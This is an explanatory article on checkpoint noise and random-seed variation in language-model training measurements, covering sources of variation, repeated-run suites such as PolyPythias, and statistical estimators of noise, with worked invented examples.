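# Checkpoint noise and random-seed variation in measurements of language-model training

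## What is measured during training, and why do the measurements vary?

Checkpoint noise and seed variation are two kinds of scatter in measurements taken while a language model trains. Checkpoint noise is short-lived fluctuation in a measurement between neighbouring checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model. Seed variation is the difference between models trained identically except for random choices. To find out when a model acquired an ability or when an internal mechanism formed, researchers plot a measurement against training time and look for a rise. Both kinds of scatter can produce a rise, dip or plateau that would not appear in a second training run.

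### How a language model trains

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its output depends on its *parameters*, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of adjusting them on a large body of general text. In each *training step*, the training program takes a *batch* of text and computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. The *learning rate* scales the size of the move, and a *learning-rate schedule* changes it during training, usually with a short climb (the warm-up) and a long decline.

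In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of the Pythia models, a family of openly published English language models, with new random choices. Each run took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or roughly 300 billion tokens in total. The learning rate peaked around step 2,000 and then fell along a cosine curve. The program saved 154 copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*: one before the first step, one each at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. For most of the run, neighbouring checkpoints are therefore 1,000 steps and about two billion tokens apart, so measurements can change considerably between them.

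A *run* is one complete training of a model from its initial parameters. Its random choices come from a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the *seed*. A program may use one seed for everything or separate seeds for the initial parameters and the data.

### Behaviour, representation, mechanism

Researchers track three groups of quantities across checkpoints. One group, behavioural metrics, is based only on the model's output. For example, Van der Wal and colleagues gave their checkpoints multiple-choice questions, including school science questions from the ARC (Easy) test set, and recorded the *accuracy*, the share of correct answers.

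A model's accuracy can stay at chance while its internal representations change, so a second group of metrics measures those representations. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each turn a list of numbers for every token (its *hidden state*) into a new list. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states, with the model frozen, to predict a property of the token such as its part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states carry the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Van der Wal and colleagues combined the hidden states of all layers using learned weights, fed the result to a linear probe, and scored the probe by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes with equal weight. They also penalised the probe for complexity, because without a penalty, a probe can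 learn to map even random hidden states to the right labels.

Metrics of mechanism, the third group, describe what a particular component does. The usual component is the *attention head*. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and for every token a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it. The weights determine how much information the head carries over from each position. Some heads put most of their weight on the token immediately before. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured this for head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens as

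$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$. A value of 0.8 means that on average 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Which head within a layer takes on this role is arbitrary, as Trott points out, so a comparison between runs cannot simply follow "layer 3, head 1". Trott's curves show the largest value that any head in the model reaches.

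An *induction head* does something slightly more elaborate. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head puts its weight on the token that followed it then, which helps the model to continue a repeated pattern. To score this, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N$ = 1,000 tokens written out twice and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the successor of its twin in the first:

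$$I_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_h(N+k,\,k+1),$$

where $k$ counts positions in the first copy, so that token $N+k$ is the twin of token $k$.

The result depends slightly on which tokens the researcher puts in the sequence. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) therefore averages a similar score over 1,000 random sequences.

### Where the variation comes from

The first random choice in a run is the **initial parameters**. Two runs with different initial parameters can end with similar loss but distribute functions differently across their attention heads.

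The seed also affects **data order and packing**. The program shuffles the documents and cuts them into fixed-length sequences, which often contain the end of one document and the start of another. The software used to train the Pythia models shuffles before packing, so a new seed produces sequences that exist in no other run. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition". Their seeds changed the initial parameters and the batch composition together.

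A closely related cause is **noise in the updates**. The direction that lowers the loss on 1,024 sequences is only an estimate of the direction that would lower it on the whole corpus, so every step has a random error. Once the data order is fixed, these errors are no longer random, because the same batches in the same order produce the same errors. They still shift the parameters from step to step within a run. Some of these shifts disappear after a few more batches and others have a lasting effect on the run, so update noise can contribute to both checkpoint noise and seed variation.

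The **hardware** can also make measurements vary. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the pieces in different orders. A run that repeats exactly on one machine can therefore give different results on another. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, describe how such errors accumulate in iterative computations. In an experiment from *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), only the hardware's own irregularity could make the runs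 differ. The parameters still diverged within 100 steps on a graphics processor, but the predictions were identical on an ordinary processor.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that rounding errors can matter as much as a new set of initial parameters. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of variation. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial parameters varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when the only variation came from nondeterministic operations in the graphics library. They then changed a single parameter by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by about ten points, although both finished near 90%. They concluded that training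 itself is unstable, so any disturbance grows to roughly the same size. They found the same pattern in a small recurrent language model.

It is unsettled how general this is. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated the single-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. *The FID Lottery* (2026), on image generators, includes 24 retrainings with every seed held fixed. It attributes the spread between ordinary runs to the intended random draws and finds no important role for numerical noise. The timing of a disturbance matters too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, report that tiny perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge in an early "chaotic" phase, and that the effect then fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline. When they introduced variation only after 50 of 500 passes,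 it still produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. The two results need not conflict, because Kwok and colleagues measured differences in the networks' parameters and internal representations, and two quite different networks can have the same accuracy.

The causes do not seem to simply add up, so it is hard to say what share of the spread is due to each. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a language model of 300 million parameters had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two causes were independent, varying both would have given $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$. With five runs per condition, each of these estimates could easily be off by a third, so this result alone proves little. But *The FID Lottery* shows the same kind of shortfall with different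 models, where the separate contributions combine to a figure 14% above the observed spread.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives more direct evidence of an interaction. It combined the initial parameters of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, in ninety full pretraining runs, and measured how well the models generalised after further training on a task. A seed's original result predicted neither how its initial parameters fared with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how its data order fared with other initial parameters (0.02). This suggests that good results depended on the combination, although each combination had only one run, so some of the apparent interaction may be noise from other sources. Variation can also remain when one cause is held fixed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models of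 1.3 billion parameters differed substantially in benchmark accuracy even when all of them read the same data in the same order.

The last cause, **estimation error**, arises after training. A researcher computes a metric on a finite set of questions, sentences or random sequences, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different number. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that if a model solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/164}$, or about 4 percentage points. Random procedures add to the error. A model that samples its answers may answer differently on a second try, and a probe trained from another starting point may reach a different score. Estimation error is not always large. Trott found that attention heads' patterns hardly changed from one test story to another.

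### Four parts of a measured value

A simple model keeps these things apart. For the run with seed $s$, the value measured at step $t$ is

$$y(s,t) = m(t) + b(s,t) + e(s,t) + u(s,t).$$

Here $m(t)$ is the mean curve over all runs that the same configuration could produce, $b(s,t)$ is this run's slowly changing deviation from that mean, and $e(s,t)$ is checkpoint noise. The last term, $u(s,t)$, is estimation error, the only one of the four that comes from measurement rather than from the models themselves.

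Take an invented run in which the induction score of the strongest head is rising, and suppose that someone could look up the true value of each part:

| Step | m | b | e | u | Measured y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 11,000 | 0.44 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.39 |
| 12,000 | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| 13,000 | 0.51 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
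| 14,000 | 0.53 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.51 |

The run's trend, $m + b$, rose from 0.39 to 0.44 to 0.47 between steps 11,000 and 13,000. Anyone who saw only the last column would probably report that the head stalled between steps 11,000 and 12,000 and then jumped by 0.07, but the stall and more than half of the jump are noise. The deviation $b$ changes when the run reaches a given value. The mean curve has passed 0.45 by step 12,000, but this run's trend has passed it only by step 13,000.

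In practice nobody can look the parts up, and it takes three different comparisons to estimate them.

When one checkpoint is measured repeatedly on fresh inputs, its parameters stay the same, so $m$, $b$ and $e$ stay fixed and any variation in the results is estimation error, $u$. For the checkpoint at step 12,000, the average of many such measurements would approach 0.41.

The combined error $e + u$ at a checkpoint can be estimated by subtracting the average of the two neighbouring values in the same run from the checkpoint's own value. At step 12,000 this gives 0.40 − (0.39 + 0.47)/2 = −0.03. The true $e + u$ at that step was −0.04, and the estimate is off by 0.01 because the trend bends a little. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent and the trend is straight over that stretch, the variance of this difference is 1.5 times the combined variance of $e$ and $u$. Dividing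 by 1.5 and subtracting the variance of $u$, known from the re-measurements, gives the variance of $e$.

We can estimate $b$ by training with other seeds. The average over many runs at the same step estimates $m$, and a run's distance from that average is $b + e + u$. Averaging this distance over several checkpoints shrinks $e$ and $u$. The five distances in the table average −0.044, close to the true average $b$ of −0.042. To measure the effect of the seed, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, also average the last checkpoints of each run before comparing the runs.

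When every checkpoint faces the same test questions, as is usual, $u$ no longer behaves like a fresh draw each time. If the questions happen to be easy, all the curves shift up together and the error becomes part of $m$. Wang points out that, for training curves in general, a smooth curve on a fixed test doesn't show the error due to the choice of questions. Part of $u$ can also be mistaken for $b$ when the questions happen to suit one run better than another. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and scored each on two halves of the test set. After long training, the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, so most of their apparent advantage came from which images were in the first half. After short training, the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, so their differences were real.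 A language model in the middle of pretraining is probably closer to the short-training case, but the only way to be sure is to score the runs on a second set of questions.

The distinction between $b$ and $e$ is less sharp than the distinction between either of them and $u$. Both $b$ and $e$ are real properties of the parameters, and researchers separate them by assuming that $b$ changes slowly and $e$ changes quickly. Suppose a run dips for three checkpoints and recovers. A researcher who smooths over ten checkpoints will call the dip noise, and one who smooths over two will call it part of the run's trend. No further measurement of that run can settle which is right. Abrupt learning makes the separation even harder. If a head forms within a thousand steps, the run's true trend has a jump in it, and a method that fits a smooth trend will count part of the jump as checkpoint noise. The size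 of $e$ can also change during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the change in representations from one checkpoint to the next roughly follows the learning rate, peaking at the end of the warm-up and declining afterwards. A noise level estimated from the last checkpoints of a run may therefore be too low for the early ones, where many mechanisms form.

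## Which sets of repeated training runs exist, and which causes of variation can they separate?

Estimating seed variation requires several complete runs of one configuration, and few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model ten times. Most work therefore relies on a handful of published collections of runs, called suites. The causes a suite can separate depend on what its seeds control. If every new seed changes both the initial parameters and the data, the suite shows their combined effect but not how much each contributes.

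### PolyPythias

PolyPythias covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each size and added the original Pythia run, giving ten runs per size and fifty in total. Each run has 154 checkpoints, for a total of 7,700 saved models. The new runs use the original training code and settings, with data from the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. According to the model card by van der Wal and colleagues, the 14M model has 6 layers with 4 attention heads each (24 heads in total), and the 410M model has 24 layers with 16 heads each (384 in total).

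Checkpoints are saved at powers of two up to step 512 and at every thousandth step after that. They are closest together in steps at the start of training, but furthest apart relative to how much the model has already read. A model at step 2,000 has read twice as much as at the previous checkpoint, while a model at step 100,000 has read only 1% more.

Anyone can download the checkpoints individually. The release also includes index files with the data order for seeds 0 to 9, so a researcher can work out which text a run had been trained on by a given step. Two groups that load the same checkpoint in different number formats may get slightly different values. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, ran all the Pythia models in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used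 in training.

The release page by van der Wal and colleagues and the model card list different original runs for the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M. The names on the release page end in "deduped", the label for a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, while the model card gives the plain names. The new runs use the standard Pile, so if the release page is right, the original run at each of these sizes differs from the nine new ones in its corpus as well as its seed, and it would be safer to leave it out.

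### What an ordinary seed changes

The nine ordinary seeds change the initial parameters and the batch composition together, and the text that two runs have trained on differs most early in training. At step 1,000, a run has trained on about 0.7% of the corpus. If the shuffles are independent, a second run has trained on a different 0.7% by then, and the two have less than 1% of that text in common. The overlap grows to about half by the middle of training and to nearly all of the text only at the end. So when a head forms at different steps in two runs, the runs differ in both their initial parameters and nearly all the text they had trained on by then, and comparing the ordinary runs cannot show which difference mattered.

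Later papers do not always make this clear. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, says that the Pythia models were all trained on the same data and that each extra run was initialised with a different random seed. The runs did share a corpus, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that they also saw identical batches, and then attribute every difference between them to the initial parameters.

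### Separating the two seeds

To separate the causes, a researcher has to give the initial parameters and the data their own seeds and hold one fixed while changing the other. What this can and cannot achieve is easiest to see in symbols. For a run with initial parameters $i$ and data order $j$, the deviation $b$ from the mean curve at a given step can be written as

$$b_{ij} = p_i + d_j + c_{ij},$$

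where $p_i$ is the average effect of those initial parameters, $d_j$ is the average effect of that data order, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The remainder includes any effect of the particular combination as well as differences due to hardware. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the variance between runs is

- $\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_c^2$ when both seeds change,
- $\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_c^2$ when only the initial parameters change,
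- $\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_c^2$ when only the data order changes.

The last two hold on average over the choice of the fixed seed. The remainder appears in both single-cause variances, so their sum exceeds the joint variance by $\sigma_c^2$. This could explain the shortfall in the 300-million-parameter experiment described earlier. From its results, $\sigma_c$ would be $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2 - 0.0082^2} \approx 0.0065$, nearly as large as either single-cause figure. This estimate is very rough, but it shows that "the share due to initial parameters" may not be well defined.

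PolyPythias has six additional runs at 160M meant to separate the effects of data order and initial parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues' model card, three "data-seed" runs keep the initial parameters fixed and vary the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs do the reverse. The notes on their release page list the original 160M run as the common reference for all six. Each has the full set of 154 checkpoints.

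The weight-seed runs may not be what their label suggests. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these runs share both their initial parameters and their data order with the original run. The data-seed runs do have different data orders, but these don't match the orders of the ordinary runs with the same numbers. For a proper comparison, Tang and colleagues added two models that share a data order but start from different parameters.

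*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used all six decoupled runs and estimated how far each training example moved a model towards the final parameters of its run. Literary text contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical text more later on. This pattern was broadly consistent across 18 model configurations. In the 160M runs, data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initial parameters. But if the weight-seed runs did not change the initial parameters, we would expect them to resemble each other regardless of how much initial parameters matter, and the comparison would be weak evidence about which cause is larger.

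Tang and colleagues tested the effects of initial parameters and data order separately. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the preference, even though the sequences contained no references to animals. When teacher and student shared initial parameters but not data order, 47% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group. The share was 16% when they shared only data order and 19% when they shared neither. Initial parameters therefore affected this transfer of preferences far more than data order did.

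The result did not hold for every model, and I would not expect it to hold for every metric. In 1-billion-parameter models from another suite, which were trained on different corpora rather than on one corpus in different orders, the share was 37% whether or not the teacher and student had the same initial parameters.

### The other suites

Earlier suites were smaller or had fewer usable checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues compare their suite with three of these. The MultiBERTs (2022) are repeated runs of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The Stanford GPT-2 runs (2021) are closer to current language models than the MultiBERTs and have many more checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues dropped seed 21 at both sizes because the medium-sized model with that seed has a known problem. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models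 in 2024, each on 210 billion tokens, but never released them.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained a suite called Parc to compare architectures. It includes a Pythia-style transformer and two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. Each of six seeds sets both the initial parameters and the data order. For a given seed, all three architectures read the same sequences at the same steps, so a difference between them cannot come from the batches. As in PolyPythias, a difference between two seeds of one architecture could come from the initial parameters, the data order, or both.

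Heineman and colleagues varied the two seeds separately at a larger scale, training ten 1-billion-parameter models that differ in their initial parameters and ten that differ in their data order. They used these models to compare sources of noise in benchmark scores. The twenty runs took 23,000 GPU hours. In the terms used above, this design gives good estimates of $\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_c^2$, but it cannot isolate $\sigma_c^2$ because it has no group in which both seeds change.

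*DataDecide* (2025) uses small models to predict which training corpus will work best for a large one. Its model card, *DataDecide c4 4M*, lists 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds, so researchers can check whether the difference between two corpora is larger than the difference between two seeds.

| Suite | Runs | Parameters | Checkpoints per run | What differs between runs | Available? |
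|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | 5 per size | 124M, 355M | 600 | Random seed | Yes |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size (BERT-base) | Final one; 28 earlier ones for 5 runs | Random seed | Yes |
| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7B | 21 analysed | Initialisation seed | No |
| PolyPythias, ordinary seeds | 10 per size | 14M to 410M | 154 | Initial parameters and batches together | Yes |
| PolyPythias, decoupled seeds | 3 + 3 | 160M | 154 | One cause at a time, according to the model card | Yes |
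| DataDecide | 3 per corpus and size | 4M to 1B | Varies; over 30,000 in total | Random seed; corpus | Yes |
| Parc | 6 per architecture | 130M to 169M | 73 | Initial parameters and data order together | Yes |
| Heineman and colleagues | 10 + 10 | 1B | About 160 evaluated | One cause at a time | Models and benchmark scores |

The number of runs limits how precisely a suite can measure the spread between seeds. If the runs' values follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With three runs, the interval is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Three runs can therefore show that a result is sensitive to the seed, but three similar results are weak evidence that the spread is small.

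Work from 2026 mostly reuses these suites. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) studies groups of models that differ only in their seed, taken from Pythia, DataDecide and another family called Delphi. It also adds a new set of small transformers that read text character by character. The experimenters vary how much training history these models share, which could help separate the effects of early random choices from those of later ones.

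### What the suites cannot show

Very few repeated runs exist above 1 billion parameters, and the ten 7B models are not public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text helps a model. Most of its results come from single runs because of the cost, but one 3-billion-parameter configuration has three seeds per method, each with new initial parameters and a new data order. The method's effect on average benchmark performance was stable across seeds, at +1.7 to +1.9 points. Its effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either that the method helps with grammar or that it hurts. Little work has tested whether mechanisms inside models of this size vary as much as they do in the small PolyPythias models.

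Most suites also use a single source of data. Every PolyPythias run trains on the Pile, and the Stanford and Parc runs all use OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. If an ability appears at the same step in every run of such a suite, the cause could be how transformers learn in general or how often the relevant patterns occur in that corpus. DataDecide, which varies the corpus, can help separate these explanations, but it has only three seeds per corpus.

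Widely spaced checkpoints make it hard to study how mechanisms form, because the most rapid changes come early. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of different PolyPythias runs become sharply more similar between about steps 16 and 256, then diverge sharply between steps 256 and 2,000. The suite's only checkpoints in that second period are at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000.

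Parc covers this period in much finer detail. Its runs last 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so they end at 2.1 billion tokens, which a PolyPythias model reaches at step 1,000. Parc has 73 checkpoints over that span and PolyPythias has 12. But according to earlier work cited by van der Wal and colleagues, induction heads form at around 2.5 billion tokens, and several other mechanisms form between 2 and 10 billion. Parc's runs end near the start of that range, which PolyPythias covers with five checkpoints, at steps 1,000 to 5,000.

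Retraining the early part of a run can fill such gaps, though not perfectly. The Allen Institute for AI made *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* by restarting a 1-billion-parameter model from its original step-0 checkpoint and saving additional early checkpoints. It warns that training is not fully deterministic and that performance may differ slightly from the original. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can measure how much the repeated run differs from the original at those steps before relying on the new checkpoints in between.

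## How much does a metric move from one checkpoint to the next?

Estimating checkpoint noise takes much less compute than estimating seed variation, because a single run with enough checkpoints is sufficient. The hard part is separating the noise from the trend. Most metrics rise or fall as a model learns, and without care that movement gets counted as noise.

### Three estimates from six values

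In an invented example, a head's induction score at six consecutive checkpoints is 0.40, 0.46, 0.43, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.52. The score rises by 0.12 overall but falls twice. We want to estimate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise around the trend.

The obvious choice is the plain standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the value at checkpoint $t$ and $\bar y$ is the mean of all $n$ values. Here it comes to 0.043. But it measures distance from the overall mean, and 0.40 lies far below that mean largely because it came first. If the trend is a straight line that climbs by $\beta$ per checkpoint, it adds $\beta^2 n(n+1)/12$ to $s^2$. A longer window makes this worse.

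Differences between neighbouring checkpoints remove most of the trend:

$$\hat\sigma_1^2 = \frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2.$$

This estimate is half the mean squared difference between consecutive checkpoints. The mean is halved because each difference contains the errors of two checkpoints, and the difference between two independent errors has variance $2\sigma^2$. The slope $\beta$ still adds $\beta^2/2$ to the estimate, however long the window is.

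Taking differences of the differences removes a straight trend altogether:

$$\hat\sigma_2^2 = \frac{1}{6(n-2)}\sum_{t=2}^{n-1}(y_{t+1}-2y_t+y_{t-1})^2.$$

The three errors have weights 1, −2 and 1, so their weighted sum has variance $(1+4+1)\sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2$, which is the reason for dividing by six. Applying the same weights to the metric values gives the earlier difference between a checkpoint and the average of its two neighbours, multiplied by −2.

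| Estimate | Values used | Calculation | Result | Added to the variance by a straight trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain standard deviation | the six scores | √(0.00908 / 5) | 0.043 | $\beta^2 n(n+1)/12$ |
| First differences | +0.06, −0.03, +0.06, −0.02, +0.05 | √(½ × 0.0110 / 5) | 0.033 | $\beta^2/2$ |
| Second differences | −0.09, +0.09, −0.08, +0.07 | √(⅙ × 0.0275 / 4) | 0.034 | 0 |

The second-difference estimate is slightly higher than the first-difference one, even though it removes more of the trend. With so few values, this difference isn't meaningful, because both estimates have a standard error of roughly 40%. With 20 checkpoints, independent normal noise and no trend, the standard errors are about 16% for the plain standard deviation, 20% for first differences and 23% for second differences. The plain standard deviation is therefore the most precise where the curve is flat,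 but second differences are the better choice where it is climbing, despite their larger standard error.

All three methods overestimate the noise when a metric rises suddenly. For example, if a head forms between the tenth and eleventh of 20 noise-free checkpoints and its score jumps by 0.5, the plain standard deviation is 0.26, first differences give 0.08, and second differences give 0.07. The correct value is zero. A researcher can leave out the checkpoints around the jump, or replace the mean of the squared differences with a suitably rescaled median, which one or two huge differences barely affect.

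### When neighbouring errors are related

Both difference estimates assume that the errors at different checkpoints are independent. If errors one checkpoint apart have correlation $\rho_1$ and errors two apart have correlation $\rho_2$, then on average, leaving the trend aside,

$$\hat\sigma_1^2 \to \sigma^2(1-\rho_1), \qquad \hat\sigma_2^2 \to \sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac{4}{3}\rho_1+\tfrac{1}{3}\rho_2\right).$$

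When errors at neighbouring checkpoints are positively correlated, they partly cancel in the subtraction, so estimates based on differences are too low. With $\rho_1 = 0.5$ and $\rho_2 = 0.25$, first differences recover only 71% of the true standard deviation and second differences 65%. Negative correlation makes the estimates too high, by 22% and 32% respectively with $\rho_1 = -0.5$ and $\rho_2 = 0.25$. Correlation affects the plain standard deviation much less. In the positively correlated example, it would be only about 3% too low over 30 checkpoints.

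Positive correlation seems more likely during training, because each checkpoint's parameters are the starting point for the next. If a batch of odd text disturbs the model and the disturbance takes 3,000 steps to fade, it will affect several checkpoints if they are 1,000 steps apart, but at most one if they are 10,000 steps apart. Two runs with different checkpoint intervals can therefore have different first-difference estimates of noise even if the models behave the same way, so a noise figure applies only to the spacing at which it was measured.

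A simple check is to repeat the first-difference calculation with checkpoints two apart, then three apart. If the noise is independent and the curve is flat, the estimate should stay about the same. A trend, or disturbances that carry over between checkpoints, would make it grow. In the invented series, the differences over two checkpoints are 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, and the estimate falls from 0.033 to 0.023. A straight line fitted to the six scores leaves a residual standard deviation of 0.024, close to the lower estimate. The scores alternate above and below that line, which inflates both estimates based on neighbouring checkpoints. Six scores are too few to show whether the alternation is a property of the run or due to chance.

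All of these calculations still include the estimation error that varies from checkpoint to checkpoint. A researcher can subtract this error after measuring some checkpoints repeatedly, as described earlier.

### Benchmark scores near the end of training

The largest set of published measurements comes from Heineman and colleagues. They define a benchmark's noise as the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of its score over the last $n$ checkpoints of a run. This definition does not remove trends, but that usually matters little near the end of training. A steady rise of one percentage point over the last 30 checkpoints would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

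On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, scores for 1-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. Thirty independent draws from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations, so this range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. Two models whose final checkpoints differ by half a point on this test may have ranked in the opposite order one checkpoint earlier.

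Heineman and colleagues also measured the last 30 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, of four OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The selected results below show noise as a percentage of the mean score.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
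| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Relative noise is very high for small models on mathematics and programming partly because it is divided by the mean score. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, a model that scores 5% has a relative noise of 20%, while a model that scores 50% has 2%. For a curve that starts near zero, such as an induction score, relative noise would be very high at first and then shrink even if the absolute fluctuation never changed, so the absolute figure is more useful.

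Noise on MMLU does not follow the general decline with model size, and the 7B model's standard deviation is probably due to a single checkpoint. The evidence comes from a test of how many checkpoints a noise estimate needs, in which Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of the 7B model's 30 checkpoints and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of the full set. On ARC Challenge, subsets of 5 came within 20% of the full set's standard deviation in 44% of draws, and subsets of 20 did so in 98%. On MMLU, subsets of 5 or 10 never came that close. Subsets of 5 gave more than twice the full set's standard deviation in 17% of draws, and subsets of 10 never did.

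One stray value among 30 nearly constant ones would produce this pattern. A subset of five would include the stray checkpoint one time in six, or 17%, and its standard deviation would then be about $\sqrt{30/5} \approx 2.4$ times the full figure. Otherwise it would be close to zero. For a subset of ten that included the stray checkpoint, the factor would be only 1.7, an error of less than 100%. A plain standard deviation can thus mostly reflect one odd checkpoint, even when computed over 30, so it helps to plot the values before reporting it.

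The 98% for subsets of 20 is also too high to expect in new runs. Each subset contains two thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with, and the close agreement is partly due to this overlap. If the noise is independent and normal, the standard deviation of 20 new values has about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true standard deviation.

A benchmark with more questions can still be noisier from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a benchmark of over 30,000 questions, and it had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks they compared. A 300-question sample of ARC Easy had less. A large test set reduces the error from the choice of questions, but it doesn't prevent the model's answers from changing between checkpoints.

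How much a metric moves also depends on the type of score. When two answers are nearly tied, a slight change in the probability of the correct answer can flip their order and change accuracy abruptly. Replacing the usual scores with a measure based on that probability raised the ratio of signal (the spread between different models) to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. For similar reasons, an average attention weight might give a smoother curve than a count of heads above some threshold, though these results concern only benchmarks.

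### What the link with seed variation means

Measuring noise over the last checkpoints needs no extra training runs, so it would be a convenient proxy for seed variation. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with a lot of one kind of noise tend to have a lot of the others. The squared correlation $R^2$ with final-checkpoint noise was 0.82 for variation between initialisation seeds, 0.86 for variation between data orders and 0.95 for checkpoint noise over the whole run.

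Each data point in these correlations is one benchmark, with its checkpoint noise on one axis and, for example, its initialisation noise on the other. A high $R^2$ means that the points lie close to a line, whatever its slope. $R^2$ would be 1 if scores varied three times as much between seeds as between checkpoints on every benchmark, or if they varied a third as much on every benchmark. So the result supports using checkpoint noise to rank benchmarks by reliability, as Heineman and colleagues do, but someone who has measured a standard deviation of 0.4 points between checkpoints still does not know how far apart the scores from two seeds would be.

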